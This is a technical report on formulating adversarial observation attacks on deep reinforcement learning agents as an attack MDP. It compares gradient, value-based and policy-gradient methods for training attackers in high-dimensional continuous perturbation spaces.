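# Training adversarial policies with continuous actions in large perturbation spaces

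## The attack as a decision problem

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. When the agent's decision rule is a neural network, the method is called deep reinforcement learning. It has produced agents that play Atari games above human level, control simulated robots and drive cars. However, a small, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can change its output completely. Researchers first found this weakness in image classifiers, and *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed that trained agents have it too. On four Atari games, shifting each pixel by no more than 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 cut the agent's score by half or more in many cases. The altered images are identical to the originals once both are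 converted to the usual 8-bit format.

Unlike a classifier, an agent makes many decisions in a row, and the harm from a bad one may appear only much later. An attacker who can interfere at every step therefore has reason to plan, and can also be trained by reinforcement learning to do so. At each step, the attacker's policy makes a small change to what the agent observes, aiming to lower the agent's total reward over an episode. The agent under attack is the *victim*, and the vector added to its observation is the *perturbation*. Attackers can also tamper with actions, rewards or the trained model, and *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), sorts the literature by the target of the attack. A perturbation of the observation is a list of continuous numbers as long as the observation itself, which makes the attacker's policy awkward to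 train.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, in MountainCar, a common test problem, a car in a valley has an engine too weak to climb straight out, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The state is the car's position and velocity, the actions are to push left, push right or coast, and the reward is −1 for each step until the car reaches the top.

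A *policy* $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general it gives a probability $\pi(a|s)$ for each action in each state; a deterministic policy picks a single action, written $\pi(s)$. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a typical setting, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, so the agent has to account for consequences well beyond its next move.

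Two further quantities measure how good a situation is. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The *Q-value* is the expected return if the agent first takes some action $a$, whatever the policy recommends, and follows $\pi$ only afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

The superscript matters in what follows because the same action in the same state can have different Q-values under different policies, since the policy determines what happens after the first step. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest value in every state. If the transition rule and the rewards are known, this is planning. Otherwise, the agent has to learn from experience, which is reinforcement learning.

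### The victim as part of the environment

The attacker's problem is also an MDP. In *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Russo and Proutiere (2019) construct it from a victim with a fixed policy $\pi$.

1. The environment is in state $s$, and the attacker observes it.
2. The attacker picks a false state $\bar s$ whose distance from $s$ is at most $\varepsilon$.
3. The victim receives $\bar s$ in place of $s$ and chooses its action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot|\bar s)$.
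4. The environment moves on from the true state $s$, according to $P(\cdot|s,a)$.
5. The victim earns $r(s,a)$, and the attacker earns $-r(s,a)$.

In a conference talk of the same title, Russo and Proutiere (2021) liken this to a man-in-the-middle attack, in which somebody intercepts a message and passes on an altered copy. For example, an attacker could shift the reading of a car's satellite receiver without touching the car itself. The car would then leave the road only because the driver steers by the reading.

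From the attacker's side, the victim is now just a piece of machinery between its own choice and the result. Averaging over the victim's possible actions gives a new transition rule and a new reward:

$$\bar P(s'|s,\bar s) = \sum_a \pi(a|\bar s)\,P(s'|s,a), \qquad \bar r(s,\bar s) = -\sum_a \pi(a|\bar s)\,r(s,a).$$

The attacker's reward and the distribution of the next state depend only on the true state $s$ and the attacker's choice $\bar s$, so the attack is itself an MDP, called the *attack MDP*. Its states are those of the original problem, and its actions are the false states within the attacker's reach. An attack policy $\chi$ maps each true state to a false one. The victim then behaves as if it followed the composite policy $\pi\circ\chi$, which acts on $\chi(s)$ instead of $s$. The attacker's value in each state is the negative of the victim's, $V^\chi(s) = -V^{\pi\circ\chi}(s)$.

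The construction requires a victim that has stopped learning, because otherwise $\bar P$ would change while the attacker was learning it. In its basic form, it also requires a victim that reacts only to the current observation, although *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends a similar construction to victims with memory. The reward in step 5 can be changed to suit the attacker's aim. Russo and Proutiere mention attackers who want to steer the system into particular states, or to make a controller oscillate or waste energy, and each of these aims requires changing only $\bar r$.

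Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the same setting the name state-adversarial MDP and prove that an optimal attack exists. The victim's value under that attack satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\bar s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\bar s) \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big],$$

where $B(s)$ is the set of false states allowed in $s$ and $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that transition. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any starting guess converges to the true answer. They also show that the optimal attack is deterministic, so an attacker loses nothing by committing to a single perturbation per state.

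Their three-state toy problem shows how much damage this can do. The attacker shows the victim state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3. A victim whose policy is optimal without interference then collects no reward. A victim that acts at random, which is a poor policy in ordinary conditions, keeps its reward because it ignores its observations.

### What the attacker knows

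An attacker that knows the environment's transition rule, the rewards and the victim's policy can write down the attack MDP and solve it by planning. Russo and Proutiere reserve the term *white-box* for this case. Most other work uses it more loosely, for an attacker that knows the victim's policy or networks, and this report uses that looser sense from here on. A *black-box* attacker sees only the states and rewards as they occur. It cannot write down the attack MDP, but it can still learn an attack by ordinary reinforcement learning, because each perturbation it tries produces a reward and a next state.

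"Black-box" has a second meaning in this literature. Huang and colleagues use it for an attacker that has no access to the victim's network but can use the training environment. This attacker trains a substitute agent on the same task, computes perturbations against the substitute and applies them to the victim. The perturbations often work on the victim too, but less well the less the attacker knows. An attacker that learns from states and rewards needs no substitute, but it must run the victim many times, and it must see the true state, which is a significant privilege in a real system.

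A learned attacker can also be a white-box one. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which groups attacks by what the attacker knows, includes one that generates perturbations with a neural network trained with full access to the victim's parameters. Whether perturbations are learned or computed is independent of whether the victim is known to the attacker.

### The budget and the size of the attacker's action

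Without a limit on the perturbation the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could show the victim anything. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the *budget*, and its meaning depends on how one measures the size of a vector. Write the perturbation as $\delta = \bar s - s$, with $n$ components. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length,

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2},$$

and the perturbations with $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$ form a round ball. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single component in absolute value, so $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ allows every component to move by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others. That set is a cube, although the name *norm ball* covers both.

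The difference between the $\ell_\infty$ cube and the $\ell_2$ ball is slight in two dimensions but large in many, because the corners of the cube lie at distance $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ from the centre. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.05 therefore allow very different perturbations, and results under one do not carry over to the other. Huang and colleagues correct for this in their experiments by giving the $\ell_2$ attacker a radius of $\varepsilon\sqrt n$.

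| What the victim observes | Numbers in the observation ($n$) | Length of the longest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar: position and velocity | 2 | $1.4\,\varepsilon$ |
| CartPole: a cart balancing a pole | 4 | $2\,\varepsilon$ |
| HalfCheetah: a simulated two-legged runner | 17 | $4.1\,\varepsilon$ |
| Ant: a simulated four-legged walker | 111 | $10.5\,\varepsilon$ |
| One 84 × 84 greyscale image | 7,056 | $84\,\varepsilon$ |
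| Four such images stacked, the input of many Atari agents | 28,224 | $168\,\varepsilon$ |

The middle column also gives the number of components in the attacker's action. In MountainCar, the victim chooses among three pushes, while the attacker chooses two real numbers. In Atari games, the victim chooses among a handful of joystick moves, while the attacker chooses 7,056 numbers for every new frame. A smaller budget narrows the range of each number but doesn't reduce how many the attacker must choose. *Optimal Attack and Defense* shows that an attacker can compute or learn an optimal attack in time polynomial in the size of the attack MDP, but this helps little when the MDP is very large.

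A budget is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the observations. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) rescale every state to between 0 and 1 before applying an $\ell_2$ limit, and Zhang and colleagues normalise the states of their simulated robots before applying an $\ell_\infty$ limit. Russo and Proutiere left some components of the observations in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, on their original scale, and suspect this is why their attack needed a larger budget to do serious harm there.

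### Gradient attacks

Before anyone trained attackers in this way, the usual attack on an agent computed each perturbation afresh from gradients of the victim's networks. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method. Suppose a network's output were linear in its input, $w\cdot x$. The perturbation in the $\ell_\infty$ ball that raises the output most is then $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which pushes every component to its limit in whichever direction helps, and the output rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the $|w_i|$. With thousands of inputs that sum can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is tiny. Real networks are not linear, but the method treats them as if they were in the neighbourhood of the current input:

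$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big),$$

where $J$ is whatever quantity the attacker wants to raise. For Huang and colleagues, $J$ is a loss that grows as the victim becomes less likely to take the action it currently prefers.

*Projected gradient descent* replaces this single jump with several small steps, returning to the nearest point of the ball whenever a step leaves it. It requires more gradient computations but works better when the network is nonlinear. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) uses seven such steps per observation.

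If an attack only lowers the probability of the best action, the victim might choose another that is nearly as good. Pattanaik and colleagues therefore raise the probability of the worst action, the one with the lowest Q-value. Continuous actions can't be compared one by one, so the attacker uses the victim's *critic*, the network that estimates Q-values during the training of many agents. The attacker shifts the false state $\bar s$ step by step in the direction that lowers $Q^\pi(s, \pi(\bar s))$. Zhang and colleagues point out that the original formula mistakenly uses the false state in both places, which scores the action as though the victim were really in that state. The corrected version, with the true state in the first place, was more successful in their tests.

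Descending the Q-function still has practical weaknesses. A poorly trained critic gives a poor direction, and several popular training algorithms learn only $V(s)$, not a Q-function. Substituting $V(\bar s)$ does not help much, because it measures the value of being in $\bar s$ when the victim is actually in $s$.

Even a perfect critic would leave a deeper problem. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return after action $a$ *if the victim follows $\pi$ from then on*, with true observations. But the attacker will be there at the next step too, and at the one after. For a deterministic victim, Russo and Proutiere derive what a perturbation is really worth to an attacker who follows $\chi$ afterwards:

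$$Q^\chi(s,\bar s) = -\,Q^{\pi\circ\chi}(s,\pi(\bar s)).$$

The critic attack uses the same expression, but with $\pi$ in place of the correct $\pi\circ\chi$, so it evaluates each perturbation as if no others would follow. The attack of Huang and colleagues also ignores later perturbations, since it uses only the victim's unperturbed preferences in the current state. Russo and Proutiere describe both attacks as first-order approximations of an optimal attack.

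Policy iteration solves an MDP by alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it. With an exact critic and an exact search, the critic attack is the first round of policy iteration in the attack MDP, starting from the policy of never perturbing anything. In each state, it picks the $\bar s$ with the lowest $Q^\pi(s,\pi(\bar s))$. This round cannot help the victim and may do great damage, but further rounds would evaluate the victim under the attack found so far and might find a more damaging one.

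Attackers can have good reasons not to plan ahead. Wang notes that the full minimisation over a whole sequence of perturbations is itself a reinforcement learning problem, which is slow to solve, and that attackers often have no access to the training environment. A gradient attack on a known policy needs no trial runs, whereas Russo and Proutiere's attackers trained for 40,000 to 60,000 steps on the simpler control tasks. Whether that training is worthwhile depends on how much planning ahead strengthens the attack.

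### A six-by-six grid

In a small enough problem, one can answer this exactly. The appendix to Russo and Proutiere's paper has a grid of 36 cells with goals in the top-left and bottom-right corners. The victim loses one point per step until it reaches either goal, with no discounting. The attacker may report the victim's position accurately or shift it by one cell horizontally or vertically. A value of minus infinity for a cell means that a victim starting there never reaches a goal.

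The victim can reach a goal from any cell in at most five moves between adjacent cells, so it always finishes quickly when undisturbed. Under the optimal attack, it never reaches a goal from 27 of the 34 starting cells. The other seven are so close to a goal that the attacker cannot keep the victim out, and it arrives in at most four steps. Under the attack modelled on Huang and colleagues, the victim fails from only ten cells and reaches a goal from the other 24 in at most 11 steps. This attack therefore at most delays the victim from 17 cells where the optimal attack would have trapped it for good.

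The attack modelled on Pattanaik and colleagues comes much closer. It traps the victim from 26 cells, but from one other cell the victim still arrives in five steps.

Both rival attacks check every neighbouring cell in this experiment instead of using gradients, so a bad linear approximation cannot explain the shortfall. The difference has to come from the attacks' objectives. The first attack probably falls short because many cells have two good actions. Going up and going left both bring the victim nearer to the top-left corner, and an attacker that only wants to prevent "up" may well cause "left" instead. The second attack avoids this by looking up Q-values, but these are calculated as if the victim will see clearly afterwards, so a wrong turn appears to delay the victim by only a step or two. Two wrong turns can then look equally bad even when only one of them leads to a place where the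 attacker can keep turning the victim back.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) reports a similar result in an even smaller problem, a two-state MDP in which the attacker may shift the victim's action probabilities in one state by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 0.2. It tests three short-sighted rules: making the best action less likely, making the worst action more likely, and moving the probabilities as far as possible from their original values. Each used the whole budget but missed the most harmful shift, which was found by the paper's own method, which takes long-run value into account.

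In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) use their own grid with added traps. The victim stores its policy in an exact table rather than a neural network, and without interference it walks straight to its target. The optimal attacker repeatedly sends it into a trap by misreporting its position by one cell. The policy is vulnerable because it relies on its observations being true, so a smoother or better-trained network would not remove the weakness.

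These examples show that foresight can matter, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does. On the six-by-six grid, one round of improvement with exact Q-values already came within one cell of the optimum. The comparison is also this clean only on small grids, where the attacker has at most five choices per state and can try them all. Even in MountainCar, the smallest task in the table above, the attacker chooses from a continuum.

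## Why value-based methods break down

One way to solve an MDP from experience is to learn what every action is worth and then take the best one. The relevant values are those under an optimal policy, written $Q^*(s,a)$, and they satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

The *deep Q-network*, or DQN, is a neural network trained to approximate $Q^*$. It receives the state and has one output per action, so a game with six joystick moves needs six outputs. To act, the agent computes all the outputs and takes the action with the largest, apart from an occasional random move to explore. To learn, it takes a recorded step $(s,a,r,s')$ and adjusts the output for action $a$ towards the target

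$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where an older copy of the network supplies the values on the right.

Acting and learning therefore both require a maximum over all actions. This takes almost no computation with six outputs, but a continuous action has infinitely many values to compare. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues, 2025) describes both maxima as infeasible to compute directly. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the DDPG algorithm, points out that the agent would have to run a numerical optimisation at every time step, which is too slow with a large network. The maximum in the target takes more computation than the one for acting, because the learner needs it for every recorded step in a training batch, which often contains 256 steps.

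### Counting the perturbations

Value-based methods can handle continuous actions if each component is limited to a few values, such as $-\varepsilon$, 0 and $+\varepsilon$, but Lillicrap and colleagues point out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components. A robot arm with seven joints and three settings per joint already has $3^7 = 2{,}187$ actions, and tasks that need fine control require more settings. An attacker usually has to set far more than seven components.

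| Victim's observation | Components ($n$) | Perturbations with three levels ($3^n$) | Perturbations with only $\pm\varepsilon$ ($2^n$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| CartPole | 4 | 81 | 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | $1.3\times10^{8}$ | 131,072 |
| Ant | 111 | $9\times10^{52}$ | $2.6\times10^{33}$ |
| One 84 × 84 image | 7,056 | $3.7\times10^{3366}$ | $1.2\times10^{2124}$ |

For HalfCheetah, a network with 512 units in its last hidden layer would need about 66 billion weights in its output layer alone. In *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning*, Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022) ran DQN with three levels per component on ordinary control tasks and found that it learned well when the action had few components but ran out of memory when it had many. *Distributions as Actions* (2025) leaves DQN out of a comparison with seven levels per component, because a simulated humanoid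 with 17 action components would have about $2\times10^{14}$ actions. Russo and Proutiere rule out DQN for most attackers for the same reason, but use it for Pong, where their attacker can alter a few extracted positions instead of pixels.

The attacker also needs more data than it can collect, so more memory would not solve the problem. In a million steps, an attacker on HalfCheetah can try at most one in 129 of its $1.3\times10^8$ perturbations. Each update trains the output for a single perturbation. The outputs for untried perturbations change only through the layers that all outputs share, so their values are close to arbitrary, yet both maxima include them. If the attacker acts on an output that is far too high, it observes the result and can correct the estimate, but the same error in a training target passes untested into the value of the preceding state.

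The grid also treats similar perturbations as unrelated actions. Two perturbations that differ slightly in one of 111 components will usually have nearly the same effect on the victim, but a network with a separate output for each has to learn their values separately. If the network instead takes the perturbation as an input alongside the state, what it learns about one perturbation carries over to similar ones. However, each evaluation then gives the value of only one perturbation, so the attacker must again search for the best one.

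### One output head per component

The exponential growth disappears if the network values each component separately. Tavakoli, Pardo and Kormushev (2017), in *Action Branching Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the network a shared body and one branch per component, and reported results competitive with DDPG. The *decoupled* Q-learning of Seyde and colleagues makes the underlying assumption explicit by writing the Q-value as an average of one-component terms:

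$$Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,a_i).$$

Each term in the average depends on the whole state but on only one component of the action, so maximising each term separately maximises the average, both when choosing an action and when computing the target. With three levels per component, an attacker on Ant needs 333 outputs instead of $9\times10^{52}$, and an attacker perturbing a full image needs only 21,168.

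However, an average of separate terms cannot represent interactions. Suppose a victim steers by the difference between two sensor readings, and the harm equals the error in that difference, $|\delta_1-\delta_2|$. Shifting both readings by $+\varepsilon$ causes no harm, while shifting them by $\varepsilon$ in opposite directions causes harm of $2\varepsilon$. If the attacker tries all four combinations of $\pm\varepsilon$ equally often, the average harm is $\varepsilon$ for either setting of $\delta_1$ and either setting of $\delta_2$. Each head therefore learns equal values for both settings, and the attacker finds a harmful combination only by luck.

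In practice the data are rarely so even. Once the second head favours $-\varepsilon$, most of the attacker's data has $\delta_2=-\varepsilon$, and the first head can learn that $+\varepsilon$ works better. Seyde and colleagues found this effect in a small two-player game, treating the players as two components of one action. The heads learned wrong values when all actions were random, but when only half were random, they learned accurate values near the best policy and solved the game. In another game they often chose a worse combination, because changing only one component of the best combination greatly reduced the reward.

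Separate heads seem to work better on physical tasks. When the two action components were accelerations of a moving point over 1,000 steps, the heads coordinated through the velocity, which both could observe. Seyde and colleagues conclude that their control tasks require coordination over time rather than within a single action. An attacker's heads may be less able to coordinate this way, because a perturbation lasts for one step and affects later states only through the victim's response.

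On ordinary control tasks with up to 38 action components, decoupled Q-learning with three levels per component competed with strong actor-critic methods. *Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) handled tasks of the same size with a grid that becomes finer during training. Lillicrap and colleagues thought it likely intractable to train "DQN-like networks" on large grids. That remains true of a network that lists every combination of action levels, but not of value-based learning in general.

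The most recent results also favour decoupled learners, though on actions with fewer components. Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker (2026), in *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)*, tested one on eight simulated tasks with 2 to 12 action components. It had the highest average return on four tasks and came within 3.4 per cent of the best method on the other four. The comparison with other value-based methods is weak, because the new learner made eight times as many updates per step as two of them, and one of those two, the fixed three-level version, did far worse than its original publication would suggest.

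The learned values of a component's nine levels typically differed by only 0.5 to 2.9 per cent, depending on the task. This matters for an attacker because a head has to detect these small differences, and with 111 components the effect of each would probably be smaller still. Training was also less reliable when it started with all nine levels. On the 12-component task, two of five such runs fell well short of the others, whereas runs that began with three levels were consistently good.

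Other recent work tries to restore the interactions between action components. *Learning from Suboptimal Data in Continuous Control via Auto-Regressive Soft Q-Network* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a one-step problem with two action components, where the data contain a few examples of the best action and many of worse ones. Separate heads undervalue the best action because each averages over the settings of the other component in the data. Liu, Gao and colleagues therefore choose the components in sequence, valuing each one given those already chosen. This can represent any interaction, but an attacker on Ant would have to make 111 choices in a row for every perturbation. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics with Factored Action Spaces* (2025) instead combines the heads with another network, and tests this on a problem with two action components. The learner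 then has to evaluate combinations to find the best one, rather than maximizing each head separately.

### Whether extreme values are enough

Decoupled learners often do well with only two or three levels per component, which suggests that intermediate values matter little. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) explains this for ordinary control. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly and is not penalised, the quantity to maximise at each moment is linear in the action, so its maximum lies at an extreme. A penalty proportional to $|a|$ can make zero optimal as well, and one proportional to $a^2$ generally favours intermediate values. The argument strictly applies only in continuous time. In experiments with four learning algorithms, policies limited to the two extremes usually matched unrestricted ones but did worse on tasks that penalised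 large actions.

For an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the corresponding condition is that the harm is linear in the perturbation, $g\cdot\delta$ for some vector $g$. The best perturbation is then $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, as in the fast gradient sign method. Separate heads lose nothing here either, because $g\cdot\delta$ is a sum of one-component terms. More generally, extreme values are enough whenever the harm is a convex function of the perturbation, since a convex function on a cube has a maximum at a corner. The harm $|\delta_1-\delta_2|$ from the steering example is convex, so its maxima are at corners, but separate heads may not find them.

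The perturbation affects the environment only through the victim's network, however, and its effect may not be linear or convex. Suppose the victim makes a disastrous move only if one reading shifts by between 0.02 and 0.03. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 that can choose only −0.05, 0 or 0.05 will never find that shift. Such cases should be rarer under small budgets, where the victim's network is closer to linear, but the attacker cannot rule them out in advance.

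The argument fails under an $\ell_2$ budget, which Russo and Proutiere use, even when harm is linear. The best perturbation is then $\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, whose components can have as many different sizes as those of $g$. The budget also limits the components jointly, so separate heads cannot choose them independently.

### Finding the maximum by sampling

A learner can avoid the grid by feeding the perturbation into the network as an input and searching for the one with the highest estimated value. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of candidates from a probability distribution, evaluates them, refits the distribution to the best few and repeats. QT-Opt, a 2018 algorithm for robotic manipulation, used this search inside Q-learning. The search requires no assumption about how the perturbation's components interact, but some of the samples must land near good perturbations for it to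 work.

Random sampling becomes unlikely to find a near-maximal perturbation as components are added, even in an easy case where every component contributes equally to the harm and only its sign matters. In that case, the best of 1,000 random sign patterns achieves on average about 75 per cent of the maximum harm with 17 components, 30 per cent with 111 and 4 per cent with 7,056. Refitting the sampling distribution improves on this, but each round requires another batch of evaluations for every action and every training target. Korkmaz and colleagues add that such searches can settle too early on a local maximum.

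Tavakoli, Ghiassian and Rakićević (2024), in *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients*, reduce the computation by reusing the results of earlier searches. They train a second network to propose actions, making the best ones found so far more probable. Their method performed competitively with DDPG on tasks with up to 21 continuous action components, and a version with three levels per component handled 38 components, or about $1.35\times10^{18}$ combinations. They argue that policy-gradient methods do better in large action spaces because they use sampling, a learned guess at the maximum and a network that takes the action as input, and that value-based methods can adopt all three. The proposal network plays much the same role as an actor, but it learns by imitating the best samples instead of following the critic's gradient.

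### Critics with a known maximum

The search is unnecessary if the critic has a shape whose maximum is known. Normalised advantage functions, or NAF, use a quadratic:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) - \tfrac12\,(a-\mu(s))^\top P(s)\,(a-\mu(s)).$$

The network outputs $V(s)$, the vector $\mu(s)$ and a positive-definite matrix $P(s)$, and the maximum is always at $a=\mu(s)$. The off-diagonal entries of $P$ model interactions between pairs of components, but a full matrix has 6,216 distinct entries for Ant and nearly 25 million for an image. The quadratic also has only one peak, so it cannot represent the harm in the steering example, which peaks at both $(+\varepsilon,-\varepsilon)$ and $(-\varepsilon,+\varepsilon)$ and falls to zero halfway between them.

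Korkmaz and colleagues use a more flexible shape for the Q-function in their method, Q3C. For each state, one network outputs a set of candidate actions and another estimates their values. A formula interpolates between the candidates so that the highest value always belongs to one of them, and finding the maximum only requires comparing the candidates' values. With enough candidates, the interpolation can approximate any continuous Q-function. An earlier version, called wire-fitting, dates from 1993 and had performed poorly with deep networks.

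The table gives the mean final return and standard deviation for these critics and for TD3, a widely used actor-critic method, over ten training runs each. The last column shows a version of HalfCheetah in which only actions inside certain spheres have any effect, which gives the Q-function many separate peaks.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant | HalfCheetah, restricted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
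| TD3 | 3,113 ± 888 | 9,985 ± 1,077 | 5,168 ± 673 | 2,277 ± 2,037 |
| NAF | 501 ± 241 | 3,532 ± 803 | −18 ± 0.3 | 4,867 ± 1,488 |
| Wire-fitting | 1,988 ± 1,127 | 7,546 ± 1,234 | 1,155 ± 421 | −2,140 ± 4,702 |
| Q3C | 3,206 ± 407 | 9,469 ± 949 | 3,698 ± 1,315 | 4,358 ± 1,503 |

The quadratic critic is far behind on the standard tasks. It has the highest mean on the restricted task, where TD3's actor can get stuck on a local peak, but its lead over Q3C there is well within the spread between runs. Q3C roughly matches TD3 on Hopper and HalfCheetah but falls clearly behind on Ant. Ant has the largest action of the three, with eight numbers, one for each motor, and an attacker on the same robot would have to choose 111.

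## What stochastic policy gradients cost in high dimensions

Policy-gradient methods represent the attacker's policy with a network and adjust its weights in the direction that raises the attacker's return, so they don't have to search for a maximum. In the stochastic version, the network describes a probability distribution over perturbations. The attacker draws a perturbation from it at every step, and training makes the draws that turned out well more likely. The gradient estimates become noisier as the perturbation gains components, which is a better objection to using these methods for attacks than the one Russo and Proutiere gave. They ruled the methods out because they thought it impossible to maintain a distribution over so many actions, but it is possible with the distributions normally used for continuous actions.

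### The score-function gradient

Consider first an attack that lasts a single step. Let $\chi_\theta(\delta)$ be the probability density with which a policy with weights $\theta$ picks the perturbation $\delta$, and let $R(\delta)$ be the attacker's payoff. The expected payoff is $J(\theta)=\int \chi_\theta(\delta)R(\delta)\,d\delta$. Since $\nabla\chi = \chi\,\nabla\log\chi$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \int R(\delta)\,\nabla_\theta\chi_\theta(\delta)\,d\delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\delta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\chi_\theta(\delta)\big].$$

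The vector $\nabla_\theta\log\chi_\theta(\delta)$ is the *score*. The right-hand side is an average over perturbations the attacker draws, so the attacker can estimate it by trying perturbations, multiplying each payoff by the corresponding score, and averaging the results. The formula does not require a derivative of the payoff, so it suits a black-box attacker and still works when the victim chooses among discrete actions and the payoff jumps as the perturbation grows.

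For attacks that last a whole episode, the policy gradient theorem gives a formula of the same form, which Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, take as their starting point:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\delta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\chi_\theta(\delta|s)\;Q^{\chi}(s,\delta)\big].$$

A change of policy also changes which states the attacker reaches, but the theorem shows that this adds no further term.

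The attacker can greatly reduce the noise in the gradient by subtracting from $Q^\chi$ a *baseline* that depends only on the state. Any such baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and the score therefore averages to zero. The usual baseline is the value $V^\chi(s)$, and the difference $A^\chi(s,\delta)=Q^\chi(s,\delta)-V^\chi(s)$ is the *advantage*, which measures how much better a perturbation is than the policy's average.

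With continuous actions, the policy is usually a Gaussian whose components vary independently. Each component has a mean $\mu_i(s)$, which the network outputs, and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Some networks output the standard deviations too, while *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) learns them as separate parameters that do not depend on the state. If all components share the same $\sigma$, the score with respect to the mean is $(\delta-\mu)/\sigma^2$, where $\delta$ is the sampled perturbation. Training moves the mean towards perturbations with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one.

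### What TRPO and PPO add

The gradient describes only small changes, because the samples come from the old policy. A large step along a noisy estimate can ruin the policy, and the next batch of data then comes from the ruined policy. *Trust region policy optimization*, or TRPO, therefore limits each update. It solves

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\chi_\theta(\delta|s)}{\chi_{\text{old}}(\delta|s)}\,A(s,\delta)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\chi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\chi_\theta)\big]\le\kappa,$$

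where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) proves that a more cautious scheme never lowers the return, and presents TRPO as an approximation that permits larger steps.

*Proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, replaces the constraint with a simpler device. Writing $\rho$ for the ratio of new to old probability density in the formula above, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) maximises

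$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-c,1+c)\,A\big)\big].$$

When a perturbation has a positive advantage, raising its density beyond $1+c$ times the old value does not increase the objective further. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms ensures that clipping can only lower the objective. This clipping applies to a ratio of densities and does not keep the perturbation within the budget.

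Both methods limit the damage from a bad gradient estimate without removing its noise, and the limit itself slows learning when there are many components. For two Gaussians with the same $\sigma$, the divergence is $\|\Delta\mu\|^2/2\sigma^2$. With a limit of 0.025, the target value in the experiments of *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018), the mean can move by at most $0.22\,\sigma$ per update in a typical state. An attacker that starts from zero must move $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ to reach a corner of the $\ell_\infty$ cube. If $\sigma=\varepsilon$, this takes at least 19 updates for HalfCheetah, 48 for Ant and 376 for an image, even if every update points in exactly the right direction.

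### Whether a policy can hold a distribution over so many perturbations

In 2019, Russo and Proutiere objected to TRPO and other methods with randomised policies. Their objection holds if the policy is a table of probabilities, which would need as many entries for each state as DQN needs outputs.

A Gaussian policy needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each component of the perturbation, which makes 34 numbers for HalfCheetah, 222 for Ant and 14,112 for an image. Russo and Proutiere chose a deterministic actor, which outputs one number per component, so randomising the policy at most doubles the output. Their 2021 talk lists PPO beside DDPG as an option for very large action spaces, and Zhang and colleagues later used PPO to train attackers on simulated robots.

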